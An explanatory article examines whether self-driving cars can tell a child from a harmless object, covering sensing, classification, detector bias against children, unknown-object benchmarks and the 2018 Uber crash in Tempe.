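# Can a self-driving car tell a child from a harmless object, and what should it do when it is unsure?

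## From a shape in the road to a decision to brake

An automated driving system (ADS) is the set of sensors, software and controls that drives a car without a human driver. Waymo (2026), which already uses such a system to run a public taxi service, reports driving nearly 200 million miles in the dense centres of more than ten cities and on a growing network of freeways. Over that distance, cars meet many objects that they must stop for, steer round or drive over, and for some of them the right response depends on what the object is.

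Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) along a residential street. An upright shape, roughly knee-high, stands about 40 metres ahead in its lane, so the car will reach it in about three seconds. The shape may be a very small child, perhaps crouching, a garden ornament that fell off a trailer, or a paper sack that the wind has stood on end. A van is following closely and may run into the car if it brakes hard, but if the car carries on and the shape is a child, the child may die.

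### From sensor data to an object

Cameras, lidar and radar each measure something different about the shape. Cameras record colour and fine detail, which can help distinguish a woollen hat from painted concrete. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure distance and three-dimensional form, day or night. Radar works in a similar way with radio waves, measuring distance and speed, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Waymo uses all three because they fail in different conditions, so lidar and radar still work when dirt or weather limits a camera's view. Speed is little help in identifying the knee-high shape, though, because a child standing still and a concrete gnome both have a speed of zero.

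The next step is detection, in which the software registers that something occupies a patch of road 40 metres ahead. Classification then assigns the thing to a category such as pedestrian or vehicle. People easily confuse the two steps, which causes much of the misunderstanding about cases like this one. A car can detect a shape accurately to the centimetre and still put it in the wrong category. It can also label the shape an unknown object, meaning that it fits no category the system learned in training.

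Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, so that the shape at 40 metres and the shape at 35 metres count as one object with a history and a velocity. Prediction uses that history to estimate where the object will be when the car arrives. A child may have moved by then, while an ornament will be in the same place.

A fatal crash in March 2018 showed how much these steps depend on one another. An Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 44 mph. The system limited its braking to 7 m/s² and could increase it by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Even within those limits, a car can stop from that speed in a little over 40 metres, the distance it covers in about two seconds at 44 mph,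 so the radar detected her early enough for the car to stop.

The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as "other" (its name for an unknown object), and after switching between the two several more times, as a bicycle. Each change erased her tracking history. Without that history, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes.

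Choosing sensors involves a value judgement, since it is partly a decision about how much to spend on safety, but nothing in sensing or detection ranks a child above a sack. Prediction can also carry a value judgement, even an unintended one. According to the NTSB, Uber's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. That was probably just a modelling shortcut, but it determined which people the car would anticipate.

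### Planning and braking

Planning turns the predictions into a path and a speed. For the knee-high shape, the software has to rank holding speed, slowing gently, steering round it and braking hard. Value judgements enter most plainly here, because someone has to choose two values. The severity weight is how bad hitting a child would be compared with hitting a sack, and the braking threshold is the probability of a serious hazard above which the car brakes hard. A designer can set both as numbers or let them emerge from training, but neither comes from the sensor data. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) argued that driving at any real speed involves risk, so a vehicle always accepts some and divides it between its occupants and everyone else. Goodall counts that division as an ethical decision, even in an ordinary manoeuvre such as crossing the centre line to give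 a cyclist more room.

The brakes then carry out the plan, and this step can also involve design choices that are easy to miss. Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that called for more braking than its limits allowed. In an emergency, it held the brakes off for one second while it checked the hazard, looked for another path, or waited for the human operator to step in. If the permitted braking could prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because the design ruled out hard braking that would only soften an impact. Since the permitted braking was already too weak when the delay began, waiting could help only if the hazard wasn't real or moved away, a way around it opened up, or the operator acted. In Tempe, none of these happened in time. A softer impact matters a great deal to the person in front of the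 car, and Uber has since changed its rule on hard braking as well.

Newer systems separate these steps less clearly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model whose parts are trained together. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects with their attributes. Another, built on Google's Gemini model, handles rare scenes that require some general knowledge, such as a burning vehicle next to a physically clear lane. A third part takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. Separate onboard software then checks those paths. Waymo also fits independent collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car if the main system fails to respond.

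All the steps are still there, but the value judgements are harder to find. Waymo trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. Both the rewards and the choice of simulated situations affect how much weight the system gives to not hitting a child, so an outsider may not be able to look that weight up in a table.

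### Misses and false alarms

The car can fail to register or react to a child (a miss, or false negative), or it can react to a paper sack as though it were a child (a false alarm, or false positive). Engineers call hard braking on a false alarm phantom braking, which matters here because of the van. A miss need not begin with the sensors. In Tempe they detected the woman early, and the failure came at a later stage.

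With a given sensor and model, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose the software scores every small upright shape from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to a child. In this invented example, 90 of 100 children and 20 of 1,000 harmless objects score above 0.5. If the car brakes hard at any score above 0.5, it misses ten children and brakes needlessly for 20 objects. With a cut-off of 0.2, it might miss only two children but brake needlessly for 150 objects. This trade-off arises because the scores overlap, since a child in a hooded coat, seen from behind at dusk, produces much the same data as some ornaments do.

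A better camera or a better-trained model can separate the two groups of scores more clearly and reduce both errors at once. Waiting can too, since the shape fills more of the picture as the car approaches, but it leaves less distance in which to stop. Uber told investigators that it introduced the one-second hold because it was concerned that false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres for no reason. In the running example, the shape is 40 metres away. Under Uber's braking limits, a car at 30 mph needs about 22 metres to stop, and a one-second hold adds 13, for a total of 35. The car therefore has time to check for one second but not two.

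Designers also cannot solve the problem by having the car react to everything. Goodall gives the example of a driver who comes up fast behind a stopped queue and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until the driver changes lanes, this looks identical to an imminent rear-end collision. To guarantee safety, an automated vehicle would have to take evasive action against many such manoeuvres every day, which Goodall considers impractical and dangerous.

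### No one to take over

Uber designed its test car to rely on a human operator as the main protection in an emergency. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The car in the running case has no such person because it operates at Level 4.

The levels of driving automation come from a standard, SAE J3016. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still the prevalent scale despite complaints about its clarity. An equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), by the role the design expects a person to play, regardless of what the person actually does. At Level 3, the system drives, but someone must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system is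 fully responsible within limited service areas and needs no human driver, according to *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Level 5 removes the geographic limit. If a Level 4 system cannot safely continue, it must bring the car to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, without human help. Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car does not count as driving automation on this scale because it intervenes only briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

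A Level 4 car's plan for the knee-high shape cannot end with alerting the operator. Whatever the car does in those three seconds follows from choices people made before the trip began.

### The trolley problem

Discussions of such choices often turn to a philosophical puzzle older than the technology. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one. Yet most would be appalled if a judge framed and executed an innocent man to save five hostages from a mob, although the numbers are the same. Foot argued that the driver must injure someone either way and so should injure as few people as possible. The judge, in her view, would be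 injuring someone in order to aid others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to aid.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody but lets five people die, so on Foot's account throwing the switch ought to be wrong. Thomson thought it permissible. She gave the name "trolley problem" to the question of why the bystander may turn the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to provide organs for five others. Lillehammer, in a later essay collection also called *The Trolley Problem*, points out that the problem is properly this comparison between two cases, although people often use the name for a single tragic choice.

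Writers on automated vehicles mostly borrowed the single choice from the trolley problem. They replaced the tram with a car that could no longer stop and asked whom it should hit. Goodall cited the trolley problem alongside a question that had come up on Google's self-driving car team about what the car should do if a cat, a deer or a child runs into the road. Goodall thought the trolley problem was the easier of the two, because it involves one decision with known consequences, whereas a vehicle is uncertain even about its surroundings. Others doubt that the comparison deserves so much attention. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argued that other design choices matter far more morally.

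Foot's driver can see that there are men on both tracks, but with the knee-high shape, the first question is what it is. Perception tests can partly answer that, though a car that stops for any solid object of that size may not need to tell a child from a gnome. The next question is how likely it must be that the shape is a child before the car brakes hard. The required probability falls as the harm of a collision grows relative to the harm of a needless stop. It is a separate question how much harm a needless stop does, and whether that harm falls on the passengers or on the people in the van. Another is who set the required probability, since nobody in the car did.

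## Can the car tell a child from a harmless object?

The better research detectors find most children in clear view but miss children several times as often as adults. Software that detects unfamiliar objects, such as ornaments and sacks, has improved a lot since 2025 but still mistakes plenty of ordinary road for unfamiliar objects. Both problems start with how a classifier works.

### How a classifier scores an image

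A classifier learns from images that people have sorted into a fixed list of categories, such as pedestrian, cyclist, car and traffic cone. Given a new image, it computes a number called a logit for each category. The more the image resembles the training examples in a category, the higher that category's logit. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The score for a category is *e* raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all categories.

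Suppose the knee-high shape is a garden gnome, and its logits are 2 for pedestrian, 0 for traffic cone and −1 each for cyclist and car. Softmax gives pedestrian 0.81, traffic cone 0.11 and the other two 0.04 each. The pedestrian score is high even though none of the four categories is right, because softmax only compares them with one another. If every logit were 5 lower, so that the gnome hardly resembled any of the categories, the four scores would not change.

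The car can also mistake a child for a harmless object. A crouching child in an orange raincoat might look more like the cones in the training data than like the pedestrians, nearly all of whom were upright, and so get a high score for cone.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities. If it gives 100 shapes a pedestrian score of 0.8, about 80 of them should be pedestrians. If only 60 are, the classifier is overconfident. Engineers check this by grouping predictions with similar scores and counting how many in each group were right. A common fix for overconfidence is to divide every logit by a constant chosen on a separate set of labelled images. Dividing by 2 would cut the gnome's pedestrian score from 0.81 to 0.55.

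This gives designers a number they can sensibly compare with a braking threshold, which is itself a probability. The classifier is no better at telling gnomes from children, since it still ranks pedestrian first and traffic cone second.

Calibration can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. If 3 in 100 pedestrians are children, the scores for children could be badly off without moving the average much. Calibration also depends on the mix of images the engineers used, including how many showed children. The engineers could not check the scores for unknown objects because they had no examples of them. Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025) note in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* that models that label every pixel typically produce poorly calibrated raw outputs and may respond inconsistently to things absent from their training.

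### Why detectors miss children

A detector has to find a child before anything can classify them. The detector draws boxes round likely objects and gives each box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a cut-off. The car can therefore miss a child either because the detector draws no box or because the box scores too low.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, recorded in Europe and the United States. Two people independently judged from appearance whether each pedestrian was a child or an adult, and a third helped settle disagreements, which produced 20,115 age labels. The researchers left out pedestrians who were less than 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden. They counted a pedestrian as detected if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box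 was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

Their main finding is that the detectors missed an average of 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The difference is 20.14 percentage points, which makes a child about 1.85 times as likely to be missed as an adult.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 5.0 |
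| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 1.4 |

Children made up only 591 of the 20,115 labels, so a detector can miss many of them with little effect on its overall miss rate. Faster R-CNN missed about 5.9% of all the labelled pedestrians but 26% of the children. The four detectors at the top of the table are general ones that recognise many kinds of object. They did better on both adults and children than the four designed specifically for pedestrians, but their advantage was much larger for adults, so their ratios are the worst.

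These are older research models, so their results are weak evidence of a current robotaxi's miss rates, though one of them, YOLOX, belongs to a family of detectors that Baidu's driving platform, Apollo, has used. Every detector missed a larger share of children than adults on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. The miss rate rose from 41.25% by day to 63.20% at night for children, and from 18.80% to 37.72% for adults. The night figure for children is uncertain because the night-only dataset contained just 68 of them.

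Li and colleagues suggest that size is the reason. Children take up fewer pixels, and the pedestrians the detectors missed also tended to be small in the image. This is consistent with size being a cause, but doesn't show that it is the only one. Testing that would require comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels. Children may also be rare in the training images, as they are among the test labels. If so, the detectors had fewer examples of children's proportions, clothes and movements to learn from.

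The shape in the running example may take up very few pixels in the camera image, as a rough calculation shows. An object's height in the image is its real height multiplied by the camera's focal length in pixels, divided by its distance. With an assumed focal length of 2,000 pixels, a shape half a metre tall is 25 pixels tall at 40 metres, and its head might be seven or eight pixels across. An adult at the same distance would be about 85 pixels tall. The shape reaches 50 pixels, the smallest size that Li and colleagues included, at 20 metres. A car travelling at 30 mph with the braking limits of Uber's test vehicle needs about 22 metres to stop, so it could no longer stop in time. A longer lens or a sharper sensor would help, but the published miss rates come from pedestrians who looked bigger than the shape does when the car has to act.

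### Pose and hidden legs

Detection depends on more than size. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including newer ones such as three versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The dataset already recorded each pedestrian's joint positions (17 points on the body and head), which points were hidden, and the direction the person faced. The researchers used the joint positions to work out the position of each person's arms and legs.

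At a confidence cut-off of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.47% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together than for people with bent knees or legs apart, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with bent arms. It was also higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from the front (by 3.0 points) or from behind (by 6.3 points). The higher miss rate for side views is worrying because people crossing the road are usually side-on to the car.

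Hiding a pedestrian's ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for a joint in the upper body and 4.7 for part of the head. A parked car that hides only an adult's legs can hide a small child completely. Li and colleagues excluded heavily hidden pedestrians, so their figures don't cover any case as hard as a child stepping out between parked cars.

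Khoshkdahan and colleagues then repeated the analysis on pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall. Every difference kept its direction and most barely changed in size, so small images can't explain the effects of pose. They did not test age, but they cite a 2019 study by Brandao in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Brandao mostly tested older methods, in which people specified by hand the features the software should look for.

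A child standing still with arms down and legs together has the same pose as a typical garden ornament, and detectors miss people in that pose relatively often. It is not known whether the effect is larger or smaller in children. Crouching would count as a bent-knee pose in this study, but most people in that group were probably just walking, so the group's lower miss rate is weak evidence about crouching children.

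In the same experiment, raising the cut-off made the models miss more pedestrians. The smaller general-purpose YOLOv12 model missed 5.92% with no cut-off, 19.79% at 0.25, 31.26% at 0.5 and 61.96% at 0.75. For most of the people missed at the highest setting, then, the model had drawn a box and the software had discarded it. The miss rate for a version of Cascade R-CNN trained on pedestrians rose only from 1.20% to 10.80%. Keeping every box would cause more false alarms, since many low-scoring boxes contain bins, bushes or shadows. Neither study measured false alarms by pedestrian group, because a false alarm involves no real person who could be assigned to a group.

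### Mannequins, statues and pictures of people

Objects that look like people cause the opposite error, in which the car detects a person who isn't there. Some are harder to rule out than others. A life-size photograph on the side of a bus can show a real face, real clothes and the right proportions, so a camera-based detector can easily mistake it for a person. Lidar can correct the mistake because it measures a flat panel where a person would have depth. Tracking gives another clue if the picture moves at the same speed as the bus.

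A statue or shop mannequin can't be ruled out by that check because it has a three-dimensional human shape, and its speed doesn't distinguish it from a child who is standing still. The remaining cues are mostly fine detail, such as skin or paint, and context, such as a plinth. Fine detail is hard to see at 40 metres because the object covers few pixels in the image. Context can mislead because an ornament may have fallen off a trailer into the road, and a child may be in the road even though the training images usually showed children elsewhere.

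The classifier's behaviour also depends on how people label its training images. If they mark mannequins as pedestrians, it learns to treat them as people. If they leave mannequins unlabelled, it learns not to detect some human shapes, and may then miss a motionless child. A designer could reasonably prefer the first policy and accept the false alarms.

Lidar may not help much with a small shape at a distance. If a sensor has 128 beams spread evenly over 45 degrees vertically, neighbouring beams are about 25 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so only two are likely to hit an object half a metre tall. That can be enough to show that something is standing in the lane, but not whether it has a face. The lidar picks up more detail as the car approaches, and successive scans hit slightly different parts of the object.

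### Objects outside the list

Gnomes and paper sacks are unlikely to have categories of their own, so how the software handles them depends on its type. A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image or every point of a lidar scan, so it has to give the object some label. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an armchair on a road that a standard lidar model labelled as part of the road surface. A box-drawing detector may produce nothing for the object. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) explains that training treats anything outside the category list as background, so the detector learns not to draw a box round it. The rest of the system then receives no signal that anything is there.

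Unknown-object detection adds a score for how unfamiliar each point, pixel or box is, and the software flags those that score above a cut-off. Researchers usually judge it by precision, the share of flagged points that are truly unknown, and recall, the share of unknown points that it flags. Suppose a scan has 1,000 points, of which 10 belong to an unknown object such as a sack. With a strict cut-off, the software might flag five points and get four right, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. With a loose cut-off, it might flag 100 points and catch nine of the ten, for a precision of 9% and a recall of 90%. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all cut-offs as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect system scores 100%.

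The other measure is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives. The tester loosens the cut-off until the software catches 95% of the unknown points, then measures the share of ordinary points it also flags. A lower rate is better. This is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, because it shows how many false alarms come with missing only 5% of the unknown points.

Two benchmarks apply these measures to real lidar scans. *Spotting the Unexpected* (STU, 2025) contains 72 drives past objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, some of them placed deliberately. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) contains 52 drives, including some at night and in rain and snow, past objects such as cardboard boxes, rubbish bags, backpacks and shopping carts.

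| Test and method | Average precision | False-positive rate at 95% true positives |
|---|---|---|
| STU, best earlier method in Li, Xiang and colleagues' comparison | 5.17% | 58.05% |
| STU, Li, Xiang and colleagues' method | 61.31% | 3.30% |
| DriveOSS, method with the lowest false-positive rate | 4.44% | 32.66% |
| DriveOSS, method with the highest average precision | 12.57% | 100% |

Much of the very large improvement on STU seems to come from training on artificial obstacles. Li, Xiang and colleagues took patches of road in ordinary scans, raised them into irregular lumps and trained the model to flag the lumps. Road and buildings supply most of the points in a scan, which biases a model towards those labels, so they also corrected for this imbalance. On the validation drives, removing the correction lowered average precision from 74.24% to 58.69%.

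The method was less successful with whole objects than with individual points. When the researchers grouped flagged points into objects, it correctly picked out only 25.58% of the unknown objects in the STU test drives, and the published scores imply that about four in ten of the objects it proposed were real. These results are partly due to strict scoring, which counts an object only if the predicted outline matches it well enough. A car could still brake for an armchair that the method outlined badly. On the validation drives, the same method picked out 50.50% of the unknown objects, so the result varies a good deal from one set of roads to another.

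DriveOSS's results are much worse, but they aren't directly comparable because its methods trained only on ordinary scenes, with no invented obstacles, and had to handle bad weather and darkness. They also show that a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The method with the highest average precision was relatively good at ranking truly unknown points at the top of its list, but it rated some unknown points as so ordinary that catching 95% of the unknown points meant flagging everything in the scene.

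### What a false-positive rate means for a drive

If each lidar scan returns 100,000 usable points, software with the best STU figure, 3.30%, would wrongly flag about 3,300 of them. At ten scans a second, a 20-minute trip has 12,000 scans, so the software would wrongly flag roughly 40 million points over the trip.

The car wouldn't brake 40 million times, because many flagged points lie on walls and verges, well away from the lane, and the software can filter out others that are isolated or vanish in the next scan. But the filtering has to be extremely good. If one scan in 10,000 still left a convincing false object in the lane, the car would have about one false alarm per trip.

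On DriveOSS, the rate of 32.66% would mean about 33,000 wrongly flagged points per scan, about a third of the scene. The test scans contain an average of about 308 points that belong to unknown objects, so fewer than one in 100 flagged points would be correct. That estimate depends on the assumed number of points per scan, but Yan and colleagues report a similar result for the same method at a slightly different cut-off. Of all the points that were flagged, truly unknown, or both, 1.07% were both.

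Flagging so much also makes the software worse at recognizing familiar things. This method scored 40.99% on a standard measure of how well its labels for the 19 known categories matched the truth before the software applied the unknown label, and 22.98% afterwards, because many correctly labeled points had become "unknown". Pedestrians are one of those categories, so a car that readily labels things unknown may lose some information about people, including how they are likely to move.

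Camera results vary just as widely. Nayal and colleagues list a method with an average precision of 95.21% and a false-positive rate of 2.11% on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images. On another benchmark, ADE-OoD, the method with the highest average precision reached only 66.82%, with a false-positive rate of 82.42%. RoadAnomaly also isn't an ideal test for driving, because its images come from the web rather than from cameras mounted on cars.

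Ilyas and colleagues counted whole objects, which is easier to relate to braking. They used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street scenes and then trained a detector to put them in an extra "unknown" category. On a set of road-obstacle images, this training raised the number of obstacles found from 142 to 474 out of 557, but false boxes also rose, from 144 to 471. On another set, Lost and Found, the number found rose from 553 to 1,245 out of 1,928, while false boxes fell from 3,932 to 2,565. Detection of known objects got slightly worse, with the score falling from 42.2 to 40.6.

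Training could reduce both kinds of error on Lost and Found because the original detector had so much room to improve. The trained detector still drew about two false boxes for every correct one on that set, and about one for every correct one on the road-obstacle images. Both sets contain plenty of obstacles. On an ordinary drive, where obstacles are rare, false boxes would make up a much larger share of the boxes drawn.

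All these tests treat people as a known category, so they measure how well software handles the ornament or the sack, not the child. An unknown-object detector might still catch a child the pedestrian detector missed, but that would need a separate test.

### What vision-language models add

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text, so a designer can ask it about a garden gnome, or anything blocking the lane, without collecting labelled examples. That makes it a natural candidate for identifying objects outside the list, and Waymo already uses one for rare scenes. Published tests on road hazards mostly use older or smaller models, and those models have weaknesses that could affect how they identify the knee-high shape.

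In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, an early model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They used about 200 dashcam clips of unexpected hazards and a similar amount of uneventful driving. For each type of hazard, they measured the overlap between the time CLIP flagged and the time the hazard was present, on a scale from 0 to 1. CLIP scored 0.67 for low visibility, 0.53 for animals, 0.37 for pedestrians and 0.23 for road debris. The researchers think CLIP loses small objects when it shrinks the image.

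When a match for any one type of hazard was enough to trigger an alert, the system raised at least one alert in 96% of the hazard clips but raised none in only 34% of the uneventful ones. Requiring a general hazard phrase to match as well changed those figures to 92% and 70%. Using a different pair of phrases for roadworks cut the combined score from 0.564 to 0.305. The researchers chose the cut-offs using these same clips, so results on new roads would probably be somewhat worse.

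An earlier system reasoned in several stages. In *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues, 2025), two vision-language models described the 200 clips and GPT-4o-mini picked out the hazards. The system's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.39 to human ones, and the researchers counted anything above 0.80 as a success. It often returned nothing for small hazards, partly because it discarded any image patch less than 175 pixels wide or tall. With the camera assumed earlier, a half-metre shape would be large enough only within about six metres. But some of the hazards it ignored were harmless, such as a bit of debris on an exit ramp that the car didn't take.

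A designer could enlarge the part of the image that contains the shape before passing it to the model. But a detector would have to find that part first, and detectors sometimes miss things.

Poor images are a further problem, though the evidence is not entirely clear. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) tested three models on street images that they had darkened, blurred and partly covered. CLIP left out at least one safety-critical type of object in 94% of the clean images and in 80% to 100% of the degraded ones, so degradation does not explain most of the failures. The measure is also harsh, because leaving out a single traffic sign counts as much as leaving out a pedestrian.

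In the same study, researchers asked whether it was safe to drive forward. Qwen2-VL's error rate was 98% to 100%, mostly because its answers were too vague to read as yes or no, which the researchers counted as errors. On clean images, only 4% of its answers gave a clear decision. Vague answers are a problem for a car that has to act, but a different problem from confidently driving at a child.

People and models also judge danger differently. In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) asked ten vision-language models and 20 drivers from Lima and New York questions about 20 short clips, such as how hazardous each scene was on a scale from 1 to 10. Across the rating questions, drivers from the two cities answered more like one another than like the models. There were no correct answers to compare with, so this doesn't show that the models were wrong. The researchers also picked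 the clips on which models disagreed most, which probably exaggerates the gap.

Newer models are likely to do better than CLIP or Qwen2-VL, but small targets were still difficult in 2026. *WildRoadBench* (2026) tested leading commercial models and open models on finding road damage in drone photographs. The commercial models did best but still scored less than half the maximum, and every open model did very badly on small targets. This is only indirect evidence about driving, because cracks seen from the air are very different from a child seen through a windscreen.

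### From single images to a moving car

Nearly all these tests score images or scans one at a time, whereas a car's sensors record the same object many times. Suppose a detector misses a child in 44% of images, close to the average that Li, Chen and colleagues found. If each miss were independent, the chance of missing the child in ten images in a row would be less than one in 3,000. But misses are not independent, because the same dark coat, odd pose or parked car affects one image after another. The true chance is somewhere between one in 3,000 and 44%, and single-image tests can't narrow that range. Repeated observations also help only if the software keeps the object's history from one to the next, which Uber's did not in Tempe.

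The child studies also used cameras alone. A car with lidar and radar may detect something in the lane even when its camera-based detector misses it. The studies also tested research detectors, while developers of deployed systems have far more data and can search it for children specifically. Companies publish little about how often their software misses children or debris, so outsiders can't tell how much better it is. The most useful disclosure would be miss rates for tracked children, broken down by distance, lighting and how much of the body was hidden, along with the false alarms at the same settings.

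Track tests avoid some of these problems by testing a whole car, including its brakes, with a child-sized dummy in its path. They can show whether the car stops and, if it doesn't, how fast it is going when it hits the dummy. They can't show whether the car can tell a child from a harmless object, because the dummy is itself a harmless object and the car passes the test by treating it as a child.

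## Does the car need to know what the obstacle is?

A car that brakes for a child-sized dummy avoids the collision whether or not it can tell the dummy from a child. That suggests a way round unreliable classifiers. If the car stops for anything solid in its lane, it has no need to tell a child from a gnome. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A car can measure an obstacle's position and size without labelling it.
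2. A car should not hit any solid thing.
3. So the car can brake for every solid thing in its path, whatever it is.

In the talk *Detecting the Unsafe Unknowns*, Schubert (2024), chief executive of the company Baselabs, proposed a separate safety channel as a backup. It would handle unknown objects and ensure that the car never collided with one.

An occupancy map is a common way to detect obstacles without identifying them. The software divides the space around the car into small cubes, perhaps 20 centimetres across, and uses the sensor data to mark each cube as occupied, empty or out of sight. The knee-high shape would fill a few cubes 40 metres ahead, and the planner would reject any path through them. The software doesn't need to classify the shape, so this works even though the training data contained no gnomes.

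### A bag, an ornament and a child at the kerb

Measuring an obstacle works best when the object is in full view. CMU Robotics Institute's *What a Perception System Doesn’t See Can Help It Understand* points out that lidar measures only the side of an object that faces it. A child half hidden by a bin therefore fills fewer cubes than the child's whole body would, and a child completely hidden by a parked van fills none. A driver who notices a small shoe under the van can infer that a child is there, but only by recognising the shoe.

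A paper sack complicates the premise about solid things. Lidar pulses bounce off paper as well as concrete, so a sack and a gnome can fill the same cubes. If the car brakes hard for both, it sometimes endangers the people in the van behind to avoid a harmless sack. If it brakes only for the gnome, it must estimate what the object is made of, which is a kind of classification even without naming the object. Aurora (2021), which develops self-driving trucks, gives the more extreme example of a vehicle that stops suddenly because its software has mistaken a cloud of exhaust for an obstacle.

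If the gnome is on the verge, a metre to the side of the car's path, the rule correctly lets the car drive past at 30 mph. The rule gives the same answer for a child of the same size in the same place, because the map is the same. But a child who steps out at one metre per second will be in front of the car a second later, when the car has travelled 13 metres. The car can stop from 20 mph in about half the distance it needs from 30 mph, so slowing down early would help a great deal. The reason to do so is that the object may be a child.

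The conclusion therefore depends on what "in its path" means. The car needs to know where the object will be when the car arrives, which can't be worked out from the object's present position alone. If the car assumed that anything might move, it would have to slow down for every bollard and plant pot. *Don't double it* (2026), a study of how to predict road users hidden from view, warns that planning for the highest possible risk can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and can create danger by making the car unpredictable. Its model sorts hidden road users into cars, pedestrians and bicycles.

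Some hazards are not solid. In July 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 105 vehicles because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). A month earlier, an empty Zoox vehicle had come upon smoke that hid an active fire scene, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). In a letter to developers that July, NHTSA also complained of driverless vehicles that failed to recognise flares and traffic cones, which matters because a car can avoid hitting a cone and still drive into the area that the cones close off.

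### The Tempe crash

The fatal crash in Tempe in 2018 is evidence both for and against the label-free argument. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs it from the car's records. A woman with a bicycle was crossing a lit road, away from any crosswalk, from the central median on the car's left. Radar first detected her when she was about 107 metres ahead of the car, which was in the right-hand lane.

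| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
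| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves along the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It erased the past positions whenever the label changed. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", so it treated the object as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

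The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, and it never gave the woman that label.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer past her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the plan depended on her stopping. By 1.2 seconds that maneuver was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

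### Why the car did not brake

Uber's one-second hold on braking, which it called action suppression, began at that point. The software did not alert the operator when the hold began. When the hold ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision would still have required braking harder than the permitted 7 m/s², so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, down from 43 mph when the emergency began, but it was already slowing for a planned right turn.

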